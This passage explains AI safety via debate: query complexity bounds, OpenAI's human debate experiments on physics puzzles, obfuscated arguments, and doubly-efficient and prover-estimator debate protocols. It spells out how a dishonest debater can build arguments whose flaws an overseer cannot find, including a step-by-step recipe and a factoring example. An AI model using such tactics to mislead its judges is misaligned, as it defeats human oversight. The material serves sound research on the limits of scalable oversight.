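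On 25 November, Weis proved that even P contains a problem whose circuits must grow faster than any constant multiple of the input length n. Zhou (2026) proves the same bound in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* and extends it to versions of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The number of gates is at least a constant times n(log n)^η for some η > 0.

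A DQC lower bound of log n + 6 would therefore no longer improve on the best known circuit lower bound. A DQC lower bound of log n + log log n would imply a circuit size lower bound of order n log n, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) lists proving a bound of that size as an open problem even for Eᴺᴾ.

Weis's theorem does not show that any question has a high DQC, because a question may need a huge circuit and still have a low DQC. If some PSPACE questions need exponentially large circuits, for example, their DQC is still O(log n). The new theorem does remove one reason for expecting DQC bounds just above log n to be hard to prove.

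### Bits and human effort

Brown-Cohen and colleagues present DQC as a measure of how much human oversight a debate requires. By this measure, oversight need not grow in proportion to the length of a computation. A judge can supervise a computation twice as long by reading one more bit, and the final check is no harder.

Bits are a poor measure of a human judge's work. At eight bits per character, 63 bits is less than eight characters of plain text, which is shorter than most sentences. DQC counts the positions a judge reads, and in a circuit each position holds a 0 or a 1 that a machine could check.

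Suppose instead that Alice defends a long contract and Bob objects that clause 14 conflicts with clause 212. Bob needs only a few bits to name the clauses, but the judge still has to read both, look up the defined terms and know some law. If a person's answer to "do these clauses conflict?" counts as one bit, that bit could take an afternoon to produce. The proof also needs a circuit that all parties know, and nobody has a circuit for a lawyer's judgement. The paper leaves open how the count changes when the judge is opaque to the debaters or when the debate requires consulting human values.

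DQC also doesn't count the debaters' work. With a million-bit input and n³ gates, Alice writes 10¹⁸ values, which would take more than thirty years at a billion a second. If the circuit is of manageable size, honest debaters can play correctly by running it. Alice writes down the values, and Bob compares them with his own. In the theorem about PSPACE/poly, however, the debaters must first play the underlying debate perfectly, which still requires unlimited computing power.

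Whether O(log n) bits are enough when debaters have limited computing power is another question the paper leaves open.

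## Arguments whose flaws neither debater can find

In the games described so far, the honest debater always knows which of the opponent's claims is false. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people, who often don't know which claim is false. The researchers fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found a way of arguing for wrong answers that they could not prevent.

### Debating physics in front of laypeople

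The debaters, who stood in for advanced AI systems, understood physics well, while the judges knew much less. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended an answer that was clearly worse. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set the demanding target of having judges pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with each debate.

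The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. In one, the reader must work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. (The level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters understood well, and that no single decisive argument could settle. A question about slinkies worked badly because nobody on the team could find a compelling explanation for how a slinky behaves, even though videos show what it does.

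At first the debaters exchanged free text in statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read no debate or only one explanation. Many workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates were still unreliable, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

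Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) describes how they screened later judges, who came from Positly, a similar marketplace. To qualify, a worker had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard.

### Rules against evasion, ambiguity and looping

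In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could avoid the weak parts of an argument. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and replied with a different question. Judges found it hard to track which objections still needed an answer.

The team replaced free text with recursive debate, in which the debaters split a claim into subclaims, pick one to dispute, and repeat with that one. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supported a position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and could object to the other's claims. The judge decided the debate on its last round, which was supposed to concern a narrow point. A dishonest debater could still make true claims that were misleading in combination, so a later rule let the debaters dispute whether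 the claims supported the answer.

Shorter statements made ambiguity worse. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over because the air no longer takes up any room. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

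Cross-examination prevents this, because the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement, what "the iceberg" meant, and the copy doesn't know which step is under attack. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters had to rely partly on trust. If an answer surprised the questioner, they could go back to the ambiguous statement and continue from there.

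Some debates could also go on forever. When the rules chose at random which debater would pick the next topic, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from reaching a claim the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the topic. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times and win the points back by exposing it, but a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no flaw to expose.

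This payment rule works only if the honest debater knows where to look.

### A mistake that nobody could point to

In an early failure, Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. As the honest debater, she believed that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, under which a fluid at a given height has lower pressure where it flows faster. She argued that one pipe therefore had higher pressure and would squirt water farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

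The point about perpetual motion might have persuaded a judge. Barnes and colleagues did not want to depend on that, because a layperson has no good way to weigh two long arguments about an unfamiliar subject. They wanted the judge to decide one very small claim, which required the honest debater to know which claim to attack.

By the end of 2020, the researchers were building such arguments deliberately. Barnes and Christiano published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree in which a wrong answer to the main question rests on answers to a few subquestions, which rest on answers to further subquestions. The tree must contain a mistake, but at the early branches it is unclear which half contains it, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every point. They thought they could build such arguments for all the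 physics questions they had been studying.

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, and both debaters know that it is flawed, but neither can find the flaw. A few false steps make the argument invalid, but it is so long that a simple search is unlikely to reach one of them. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Some honest arguments look the same to the judge as obfuscated ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is true, but the argument is long, and a few false steps would be enough to ruin it. The dishonest debater claims that some steps are false but admits to not knowing which. In either case, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other disputes. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because all the steps in the honest argument are true and so are almost all the steps in the obfuscated one. The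 judge cannot tell the two apart unless the honest debater can show that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one.

The evidence from the experiments is thin. Neither account gives the number of debates, how often the dishonest debater won or how often an obfuscated argument fooled a judge, so there is no measured failure rate. In a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can make arguments whose flaws neither side can find. The researchers had written a number of such arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so a better physicist might have found some quickly. The debaters were also people, and a trained system might be better or worse at hiding flaws or finding them.

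Irving and others had pointed out this theoretical possibility years earlier, noting that perfect play might require too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation on purpose, in ordinary language and on ordinary questions.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general method:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
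2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Check that the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would help your case if you could assume it even though it was false.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
5. Repeat this many times.

The honest debater would attack the subclaim if it were obviously false, or the step from the subclaim to the answer if the subclaim were obviously true. When the subclaim seems 50% likely to be true, the honest debater knows that at least one of the two is wrong but has no reason to attack one rather than the other.

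The honest debater can say that the two claims are not both true. The rules allowed this by having debaters take the dishonest side's earlier answers as given when answering a question, so the honest debater could give the subclaim a probability of 50% and the next step a probability of 0% if the subclaim was true. But this rule also helps the dishonest debater. After many rounds, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has many false claims that everyone must assume, and these make a false conclusion easy to defend.

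A version in formal logic shows where the flaw is. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, as far as either debater knows, and claims both A and A ⇒ F ("if A, then F"). In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true and true if A is false, so exactly one of Alice's two claims is false.

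She then picks two more statements of the same kind, B and C. She supports A with the claims B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. She supports A ⇒ F in the same way, using C. Now she has made four claims, and again exactly one is false:

| Situation | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | B ⇒ A |
| A and B are both false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A and C are both true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A is true and C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

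These four situations are equally likely, so Bob has a one in four chance of choosing the false claim. Each further level doubles the number of claims without adding another false one. After 20 levels, Alice has made more than a million claims at the bottom of the tree, and one is false.

In the logical version, the claims at the bottom are no easier to check than A, B and C were, so a judge might not accept any of them. Alice would do better with a question that breaks down into claims the judge can check easily.

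### Hiding a prime factor

Factoring provides such a question. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a public challenge, is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Both debaters can still show that it is composite, meaning not prime.

A smaller number shows how this is possible. If 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Related tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

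Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a primality test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which range to challenge. If he could always tell which half of a range contained the smaller factor, he could find that factor in about a thousand halvings. Finding the flaw in Alice's argument is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

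The same argument fits on a small scale with 993,673. Any computer can factor this number at once, but imagine that both debaters find it as hard as RSA-2048. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 997. So Alice only needs to rule out the numbers from 0 to 999:

- She splits them into ten ranges of a hundred and says that none contains a prime factor.
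- Bob challenges one range, and she splits it into ten ranges of ten.
- Bob challenges one of those, and she splits it into single numbers.
- Bob challenges one number, and the judge checks it by division.

This tree has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 claims at the bottom. Only the claim about 613 is false, since 613 × 1,621 = 993,673. Bob has to guess at each of the three levels, with a one in ten chance of being right each time, so he finds the flaw in about one in 1,000 debates. In the rest, the judge confirms that some other number, such as 614, is not a factor, and Alice wins.

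Repeating the debate doesn't help much. If Bob guesses at random each time, he has a 37% chance of not having found the flaw after 1,000 debates. If he kept a list so that he never challenged the same number twice, he would be checking the whole argument.

The judge learns almost nothing from a single debate. Suppose the judge thinks an argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one false step in 1,000. If a random check finds a true step, the judge's estimate of the probability that the argument is flawed should fall from 50% to 49.97%. For RSA-2048, with about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers to rule out, random checks would never make a noticeable difference.

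The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored has 896 bits, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048. Weis (2026) gives its two prime factors in *RSA-896*, having found them with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second record in 16 days and explains why RSA-2048 is still out of reach for non-quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the public does not know whether factoring has become easier.

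The tactic would still work even if it had, because it requires only a problem that both debaters find hard. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any text into an apparently random string of bits, provide another such problem. Among 2²⁰⁰ different texts, about 2¹⁰⁰ should have a hash that begins with 100 zeros. Both debaters can be practically certain that such a text exists, but a randomly chosen text has only a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Alice can claim that no such text exists and split the texts into ranges as before.

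### From PSPACE to MA

The proof that debate can decide PSPACE questions requires Bob to choose a false half whenever Alice lies. The researchers never expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. They hoped trained systems would learn concepts that let them solve some very large problems quickly, and could then explain just the parts the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think this hope was "overly optimistic".

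*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the theory of debate, shows how debate can stop saving work. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps that people can't judge, and each step expands into 1,000 steps that they can. Written out in full, the argument that people can judge has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write out her 1,000 steps, Bob would pick a false one, and Alice would expand only that one, so the debaters would write about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But this works only if Bob can tell which step is false. If neither debater knows, Bob has to check the expansion of every step, a million steps in all.

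Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only what that debater can verify. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to MA. A polynomial-time Bob is in much the same position as Arthur, the judge in MA. He can check every step of a short argument but only sample the steps of an exponentially long one.

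This is consistent with the earlier point that debate can decide only questions in P if both honest strategies run in polynomial time, because that point assumes the debaters work everything out from scratch. MA also covers cases in which Alice starts with something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. The comparison with MA is an analogy for trained systems, not a theorem about them.

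The loss is large because a judge can decide NP questions with a single system and no opponent, and MA adds only coin tosses and a small chance of error to NP. By this analogy, obfuscated arguments take away nearly all the extra questions that a second debater was supposed to help the judge answer.

Debate can still save the judge time. One reader of the 2020 post suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate, published in 2023, gives a protocol for that case. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that anyone with enough computing power to write out a whole argument could also check it with a model trained to imitate a human judge.

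The limit matters because much of what experts know has no short explanation. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may be right to be 90% confident in an answer, even though an argument that a layperson could check at every step might take far too long to write. Trained systems could have the same difficulty with rules of thumb. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule because it worked throughout training. In principle, the model could defend the rule by stating how well it worked on each half of the training data and inviting the opponent to challenge one of the figures. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule did on each example, so neither would know which figure to dispute.

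### Banning arguments that look suspicious

A judge could try to reject obfuscated arguments on sight. This would probably work for factoring, and Barnes and Christiano do not think their RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. Alice's argument amounts to an enormous search, while Bob can give a fairly short proof that the test for composite numbers works. A rule against arguments like Alice's would do little to hinder honest debaters.

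Physics is less clear. Barnes said in the interview that an obfuscated argument in mechanics might look "a bit fishy" to her, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like, and judges are usually in this position.

A ban on long and fragile arguments would also rule out honest ones. Barnes and Christiano drew part of the tree for two honest arguments in physics. One tree had about 30 points with less than half of it filled in. The other had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a claim simple enough to judge. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of the points in this second tree.

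The disagreements at the bottom of an honest tree can also be tiny. In one of the honest arguments, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The rules scored debaters on the probabilities they gave, so that overconfident debaters would lose points when they were wrong. Without this scoring, a debater who said 99.99% when the right figure was 98% would win 98% of the time.

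But this kind of scoring requires a very accurate judge. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.99%, the dishonest one gives it 96%, and each is scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the judge's verdict. The honest debater scores higher on average only if the judge accepts the claim more than 99.3% of the time. A judge who wrongly rejects one true claim in a hundred would therefore reward the dishonest debater for doubting a sound argument.

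The judge also cannot insist that debaters give the reasoning that led them to their answer, because honest experts use intuitions and shortcuts, which they would have to replace with long explicit arguments. One reader proposed a separate debate about whether an argument was obfuscated. A reply objected that an expert's only reason for thinking so may be that approaching the problem this way feels messy, and an opponent can demand a justification for that too.

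### Asking whether someone would have found the flaw

A more promising idea is to judge a failure to find a flaw by how hard the flaw would be to find. Bob's failure to name a factor of RSA-2048 is no evidence that the number is prime, because he would fail even if it were composite. But Alice's failure to find a mistake in a short proof that the test for composite numbers works is good evidence that the proof is sound. This approach works when the judge knows how hard each search is.

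Often the judge doesn't know. Even specialists misjudge this, as Barnes and Christiano note, since mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

Bob might be able to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she doesn't have. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting him set her test problems. He secretly chooses two large primes, multiplies them and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so if she confidently but wrongly says no, he can prove it. The judge then has a reason to distrust her when she says the same about RSA-2048.

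A commenter on the post pointed out an obvious defence for Alice. She can say "I don't know" to the test problems and still claim to know the answer to the real one. Saying "I don't know" would count against her only if the judge had some assurance that the test problems and the real one were equally hard. The reply conceded that nobody knew how to express this requirement in a useful form.

Bob can't make a test for every problem. Suppose the task is to take a random text and find an ending for it that gives a hash starting with many zeros. To make a test problem with a known answer, Bob would have to find such an ending himself, which is just as hard. But if the task is to find a text with a given hash, he can choose a text, compute its hash and set that hash as the problem. So a small change to the problem can determine whether the method works.

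### Relying only on robust arguments

The judge could also refuse to trust any conclusion that depends on every step being right. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and its conclusion holds unless at least 200 are false. If the conclusion is false, Bob can pick a step at random, without knowing where the flaws are, and have at least a one in five chance of finding a false one. Over 20 debates, he has about a 99% chance of finding at least one.

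Counting primes shows the difference between fragile and robust conclusions. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count exactly in short ranges but must estimate in longer ones, although they happen to know the exact total for one long range. Suppose Alice overstates that total by eight. Each time she splits a range, she adjusts her estimates so that they add up to her claim, and Bob cannot tell which half is wrong. If the estimates are good, her argument contains roughly eight errors. If the long range is split into 1,024 short ones and Bob checks one at random, he would find an error in about one debate out of 128.

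If Alice overstated the total by 512 and the errors were spread in the same way, Bob would find an error in about half of the debates. The judge could therefore have some confidence in an approximate total, though not in an exact one.

Many conclusions can't be approximate in this way. A single wrong sign broke one of the arguments that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors.

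Nobody knows how many questions allow obfuscated arguments. A commenter on the 2024 post noted that the dishonest debater has to spread the chance of an error thinly over many steps. This is easy with factors but may be noticeably hard on other subjects. In many everyday tasks, such as finding the best product or plan, extra work tends to lead to better answers, so Bob can often beat Alice's answer with more computing time. Factoring is different because, as someone replied to the commenter, there is an extremely wide gap between finding nothing and finding a factor.

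Barnes and Christiano thought researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. Prover-estimator debate later took roughly this approach. Otherwise, they thought, people would need a way other than debate to decide when to trust what a model has learned from its data.

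## Debate when the whole argument is written out

Obfuscated arguments work because Alice can make more claims than Bob has time to check. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that avoid this, because Alice's whole argument is short enough for both debaters to work through. In these protocols, which they call doubly-efficient, an honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less.

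The dishonest debater may still have unlimited computing power. In the 2018 theorem both debaters had it, so an honest debater might have had to search every possible solution to win. Under doubly-efficient rules, the honest debater must be able to win without such a search, whatever the opponent does. With this requirement, the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie becomes something researchers can prove for a particular set of rules.

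The name comes from earlier work on delegated computing, in which a customer has an untrusted computer run a long program and wants to check the result in much less time than the program took. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) credits Canetti and colleagues with studying competing provers for this purpose in 2013.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives an AI system this plan:

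1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw.
3. Combine the results statistically.
4. Look for the sources of differences between the studies.

Ordinary code can do the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The plan is then a program M that takes T steps, some of which query the oracle. The oracle can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

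A debater's query to the oracle represents an AI system predicting what a person would say, while the judge's query represents asking a real person. Only the judge's queries count towards the human effort required. In this model, both debaters can predict human answers accurately but may misreport them.

The protocol for checking a single gate required all parties to know the circuit, but with an oracle, nobody needs to know how the judgement works.

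Completeness and soundness here are probabilities, c and s. If the right answer is yes, an honest Alice must win with probability at least c, and if it is no, an honest Bob must limit Alice's probability of winning to at most s. The protocol requires c > 1/2 and s < 1/2. If the debate involves no randomness, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest debater always wins.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proposal, human raters answer the judge's questions during training. After training, the two systems keep debating without human raters, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob reports a flaw. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system could give its opening answer without further debate.

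### Checking one step of many

One of the protocols reuses the halving game. The judge checks the single step left at the end, asking a person at most one question.

Unlike the computations in the PSPACE theorem, this one is short enough for both debaters to run in full. Alice runs M once and reads the midpoints from her record. Bob runs the first half and compares his result with her midpoint. If they differ, he disputes the first half, and otherwise he disputes the second. This takes him T/2 steps in the first round, T/4 in the next and so on, which adds up to less than T. (The paper's summary of the rules sends the debate into the half that Bob did not dispute, but the proof needs the disputed half.)

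If the computation takes a million steps and its memory holds 10,000 bits, the judge reads about 200,000 bits of midpoints.

With cross-examination, the judge can read much less. Alice writes a transcript with an entry for every step. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong and points to the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step. This is like checking a single gate of a circuit, except that the step may be a question for a person.

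If Alice's final answer is false, Bob can run M himself and name the first entry where his transcript differs from hers. Suppose the literature search finds 200 studies and Alice marks number 137 as sound, although its researchers lost track of half the participants. Bob names that entry, so a person has to read only that study instead of all 200.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him great power through a few key phrases. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice these phrases. Without debate, expert lawyers would have to check the entire text to guard against this. In a debate, an opponent who knew the law as well as Moses could read all of it and show the judge the phrase that mattered.

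Alice may also have to find a solution before she can defend it. Suppose the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn, without supplying a plan. Alice then writes a plan and a justification for each step, which together serve as a witness. The program M checks every justification and carries out the plan, and the debate proceeds as before. The theorem counts the time an honest Alice needs to defend the witness, but not the time to find it.

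Debate with the whole argument written out covers the problems in NP, and those in MA when judgement is random, with oracle questions allowed in both cases. It does not recover the questions that debate loses when the debaters have limited computing power. For the questions that remain, it reduces the human work from as many as T judgements to one when people's answers are predictable.

### Why Alice cannot hide the flaw

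When Alice claimed that 993,673 was prime, Bob had to guess which of her 1,000 claims was false. If she has to write them all out at the start, he can divide 993,673 by each number in turn and identify the entry for 613 as the false one. For RSA-2048, she would have to write about 2¹⁰²⁴ entries. No debater limited to polynomial time could check a transcript of that length, so the theorem does not apply in this case.

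Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice in a debate of manageable length. She can use it to choose the most confusing false transcript, but that transcript still has T entries, and Bob can find a wrong entry by running M.

Alice also has less freedom than in recursive debate, where she could choose subclaims whose truth Bob couldn't determine. Here all parties agree on M before the debate, and Bob can answer every query M makes because both debaters have the same oracle. If he couldn't predict some of the human answers, he might know that Alice's conclusion was false without knowing which entry to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate AI systems' ability to predict these answers, and they leave open whether the debaters could manage with an oracle that is only approximately right.

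### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also consider an oracle that gives random answers, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. The program M then gives the right answer with probability greater than two thirds.

Bob can no longer find errors by comparing Alice's transcript with his own, because two honest runs may differ. Irving and colleagues had met this problem in the example of 1,000 coin tosses that all come up heads. The new protocol prevents Alice from choosing the outcomes. Each step goes as follows:

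1. Alice states the probability p that the next entry is a 1.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's number.
3. They add the two numbers and subtract 1 if the total is 1 or more. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or stops it.

If Bob stops the debate at an oracle question, the judge asks many people that question and compares p with the share who say yes. Alice loses if the difference is too large and wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry determines the winner.

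Suppose Alice says there is a 0.75 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in some study. She then supplies the number 0.62 and Bob supplies 0.75, which add up to 1.37. Keeping only the fractional part gives 0.37, which is below Alice's stated probability, so the entry is 1 and the study is excluded. If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge sends the question to human raters.

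The sum is random if at least one debater picks a random number. Alice could still control the result if she saw Bob's number before choosing hers. Cross-examination prevents this because separate copies of the debaters can supply the numbers.

In the coin-toss example, if Alice states the true probability of heads, one half, she will get heads only about half the time. To get 1,000 heads in a row, she would need to state a probability close to 1, and Bob could then stop the debate and win. A dishonest Bob gains nothing by stopping after a toss he dislikes, because the judge checks only the stated probability, which an honest Alice has given accurately.

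### Many small lies

Alice can still misstate every probability by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Over a long computation, these errors might add up to a false conclusion, depending on how sensitive M is to the oracle's answers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. A program M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every input x and every other oracle O′,

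|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K × max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where Mᴼ means M run with the oracle O, and the maximum is over all questions z. So if no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final result changes by less than K points.

The paper compares two statistics about a population. Suppose M surveys 1,000 people to find the average answer to a yes-or-no question. If each person's probability of saying yes is off by 0.1 percentage points, the average is off by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. Suppose instead that M checks whether an odd number of people say yes. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the result is wrong about 43% of the time, and K is about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a statistic means much when the answers are uncertain.

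Majority votes fall between these extremes. Suppose M asks 101 randomly chosen people the same question and goes with the majority. If 90% of the population would say yes, K is about 2. If only 55% would, K is about 7, because a small shift in opinion could easily change the result.

The table gives the resources each protocol uses, leaving out constant factors except where the judge asks at most one question. S is the amount of memory M uses, and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

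| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | at most one |
| Full transcript | T log T | l log T | at most one |
| Full transcript with random answers | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

In the best single-prover method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, the judge's time grows with S² instead of S, and the method does not work when the computation queries an oracle.

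When people's answers are random, the number of questions they must answer doesn't depend on T, but debate saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T. In a close vote, K grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so debate would save little or nothing.

For the caffeine review, K should be small if many studies agree and larger if one borderline study could change the conclusion. The protocol takes K as given, and nothing in the debate checks it. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar condition called stability.

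### Twenty million judgements

The number of questions the judge asks may be constant, but it is very large. The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number. Honest debaters don't challenge small misstatements. If Alice is off by less than 1/d on every question, the probability of the final result changes by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. To enforce this limit, the judge rules against Alice if her probability differs from the human answers by 1/(4d) or more.

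When K is 1, this margin is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. The judge therefore needs a far larger sample:

192 × d² × log 100 = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million answers,

where log is the natural logarithm. If each answer took a minute, one disputed step would require about 166 years of full-time work. When K is 7, the formula gives nearly a billion answers.

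A researcher could skip the debate and have people answer every question in M. This would take at most T human judgements and give the right answer more than two thirds of the time, whereas the theorem guarantees the honest debater only a 60% chance of winning. With the published constants and K equal to 1, a debate that Bob stops therefore saves human effort only if people would have to answer more than about 20 million questions in M, far more than a review of 200 studies would require.

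The proof doesn't try to minimize the constants. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and sharper bound on sampling error, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers. Exposing a large lie takes far fewer. If Alice says 75% when the true figure is 50%, a hundred raters will almost certainly show that she is wrong. The theorem needs millions because it must also handle a debater who lies slightly at every step. The judge asks raters only if Bob stops the debate.

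The honest debaters need even more samples than the judge. In the proof, each of them draws about 50 million samples per step for a computation of 1,000 steps with K equal to 1. These samples are the debaters' own predictions of human answers, so drawing them takes computing time but no human effort.

A 60% chance of the right result is enough in principle, because the parties can repeat the debate and accept the majority result. About 130 debates raise that chance to 99%.

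Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of this theorem in Lean. In the Lean code, the protocol supplies the randomness, so the debaters do not have to flip a coin together. The constants also differ, and they advise trusting the Lean ones if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide that accompanies the code, the proof measures time only by counting oracle questions. It also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

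The Lean proof rules out a mistake in the mathematics of that version, but it cannot show that the model fits real debates. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". In reply to a question, he explained that the figures of 3/5 in the theorem were probabilities of success and only needed to be above one half.

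### Arguments too long to write out

These guarantees apply only when Alice can write out in full an argument that humans can judge. This may be realistic for a contract or a literature review. But an AI system may quickly reach a correct answer by steps that no person could judge, and an argument that people could check might be far longer.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a theoretical reason why the difference can't be too great. Human judgement and the AI system's reasoning are both computations. Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a standard conjecture, any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. There should therefore be a version that humans can judge, with a length polynomial in that of the original. This is little help in practice if the polynomial is large. For example, if the number of steps is raised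 to the fourth power, 1,000 steps become a trillion.

The post suggests that this could happen with rules of thumb learned in training, because justifying one of these rules in a way people could judge might take an argument as long as the entire training data.

The post models this situation with a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems know and people don't. It can answer yes, no or "I don't know", and each answer can be reproduced by a much longer series of steps that people can judge. Alice now writes a short transcript that relies on this oracle, and the debaters expand only the entry that Bob disputes.

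This brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can fill her transcript with questions that the second oracle answers with "I don't know", and claim that the answer to each is no. Bob may then have to expand every entry to find a false one.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding the problems where they arise. In slides about the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments under future work. Li and colleagues describe the protocol as solving "a more limited class of problems" than later protocols do. The paper ends with the question of whether some model of debate could always give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring a polynomial-length transcript that a human can judge.

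## The rules of prover-estimator debate

Recursive debate follows a short path through a long argument, but it fails when Bob can't tell which subclaim is false. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this failure but doesn't follow a short path.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path, but Bob now estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice chooses which subclaim to expand. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, call Alice the prover and Bob the estimator. In the debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, the honest debater could often say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which was a losing answer but can be the best one available under the new rules. A July 2026 revision changed the scoring, and a debate now goes as follows.

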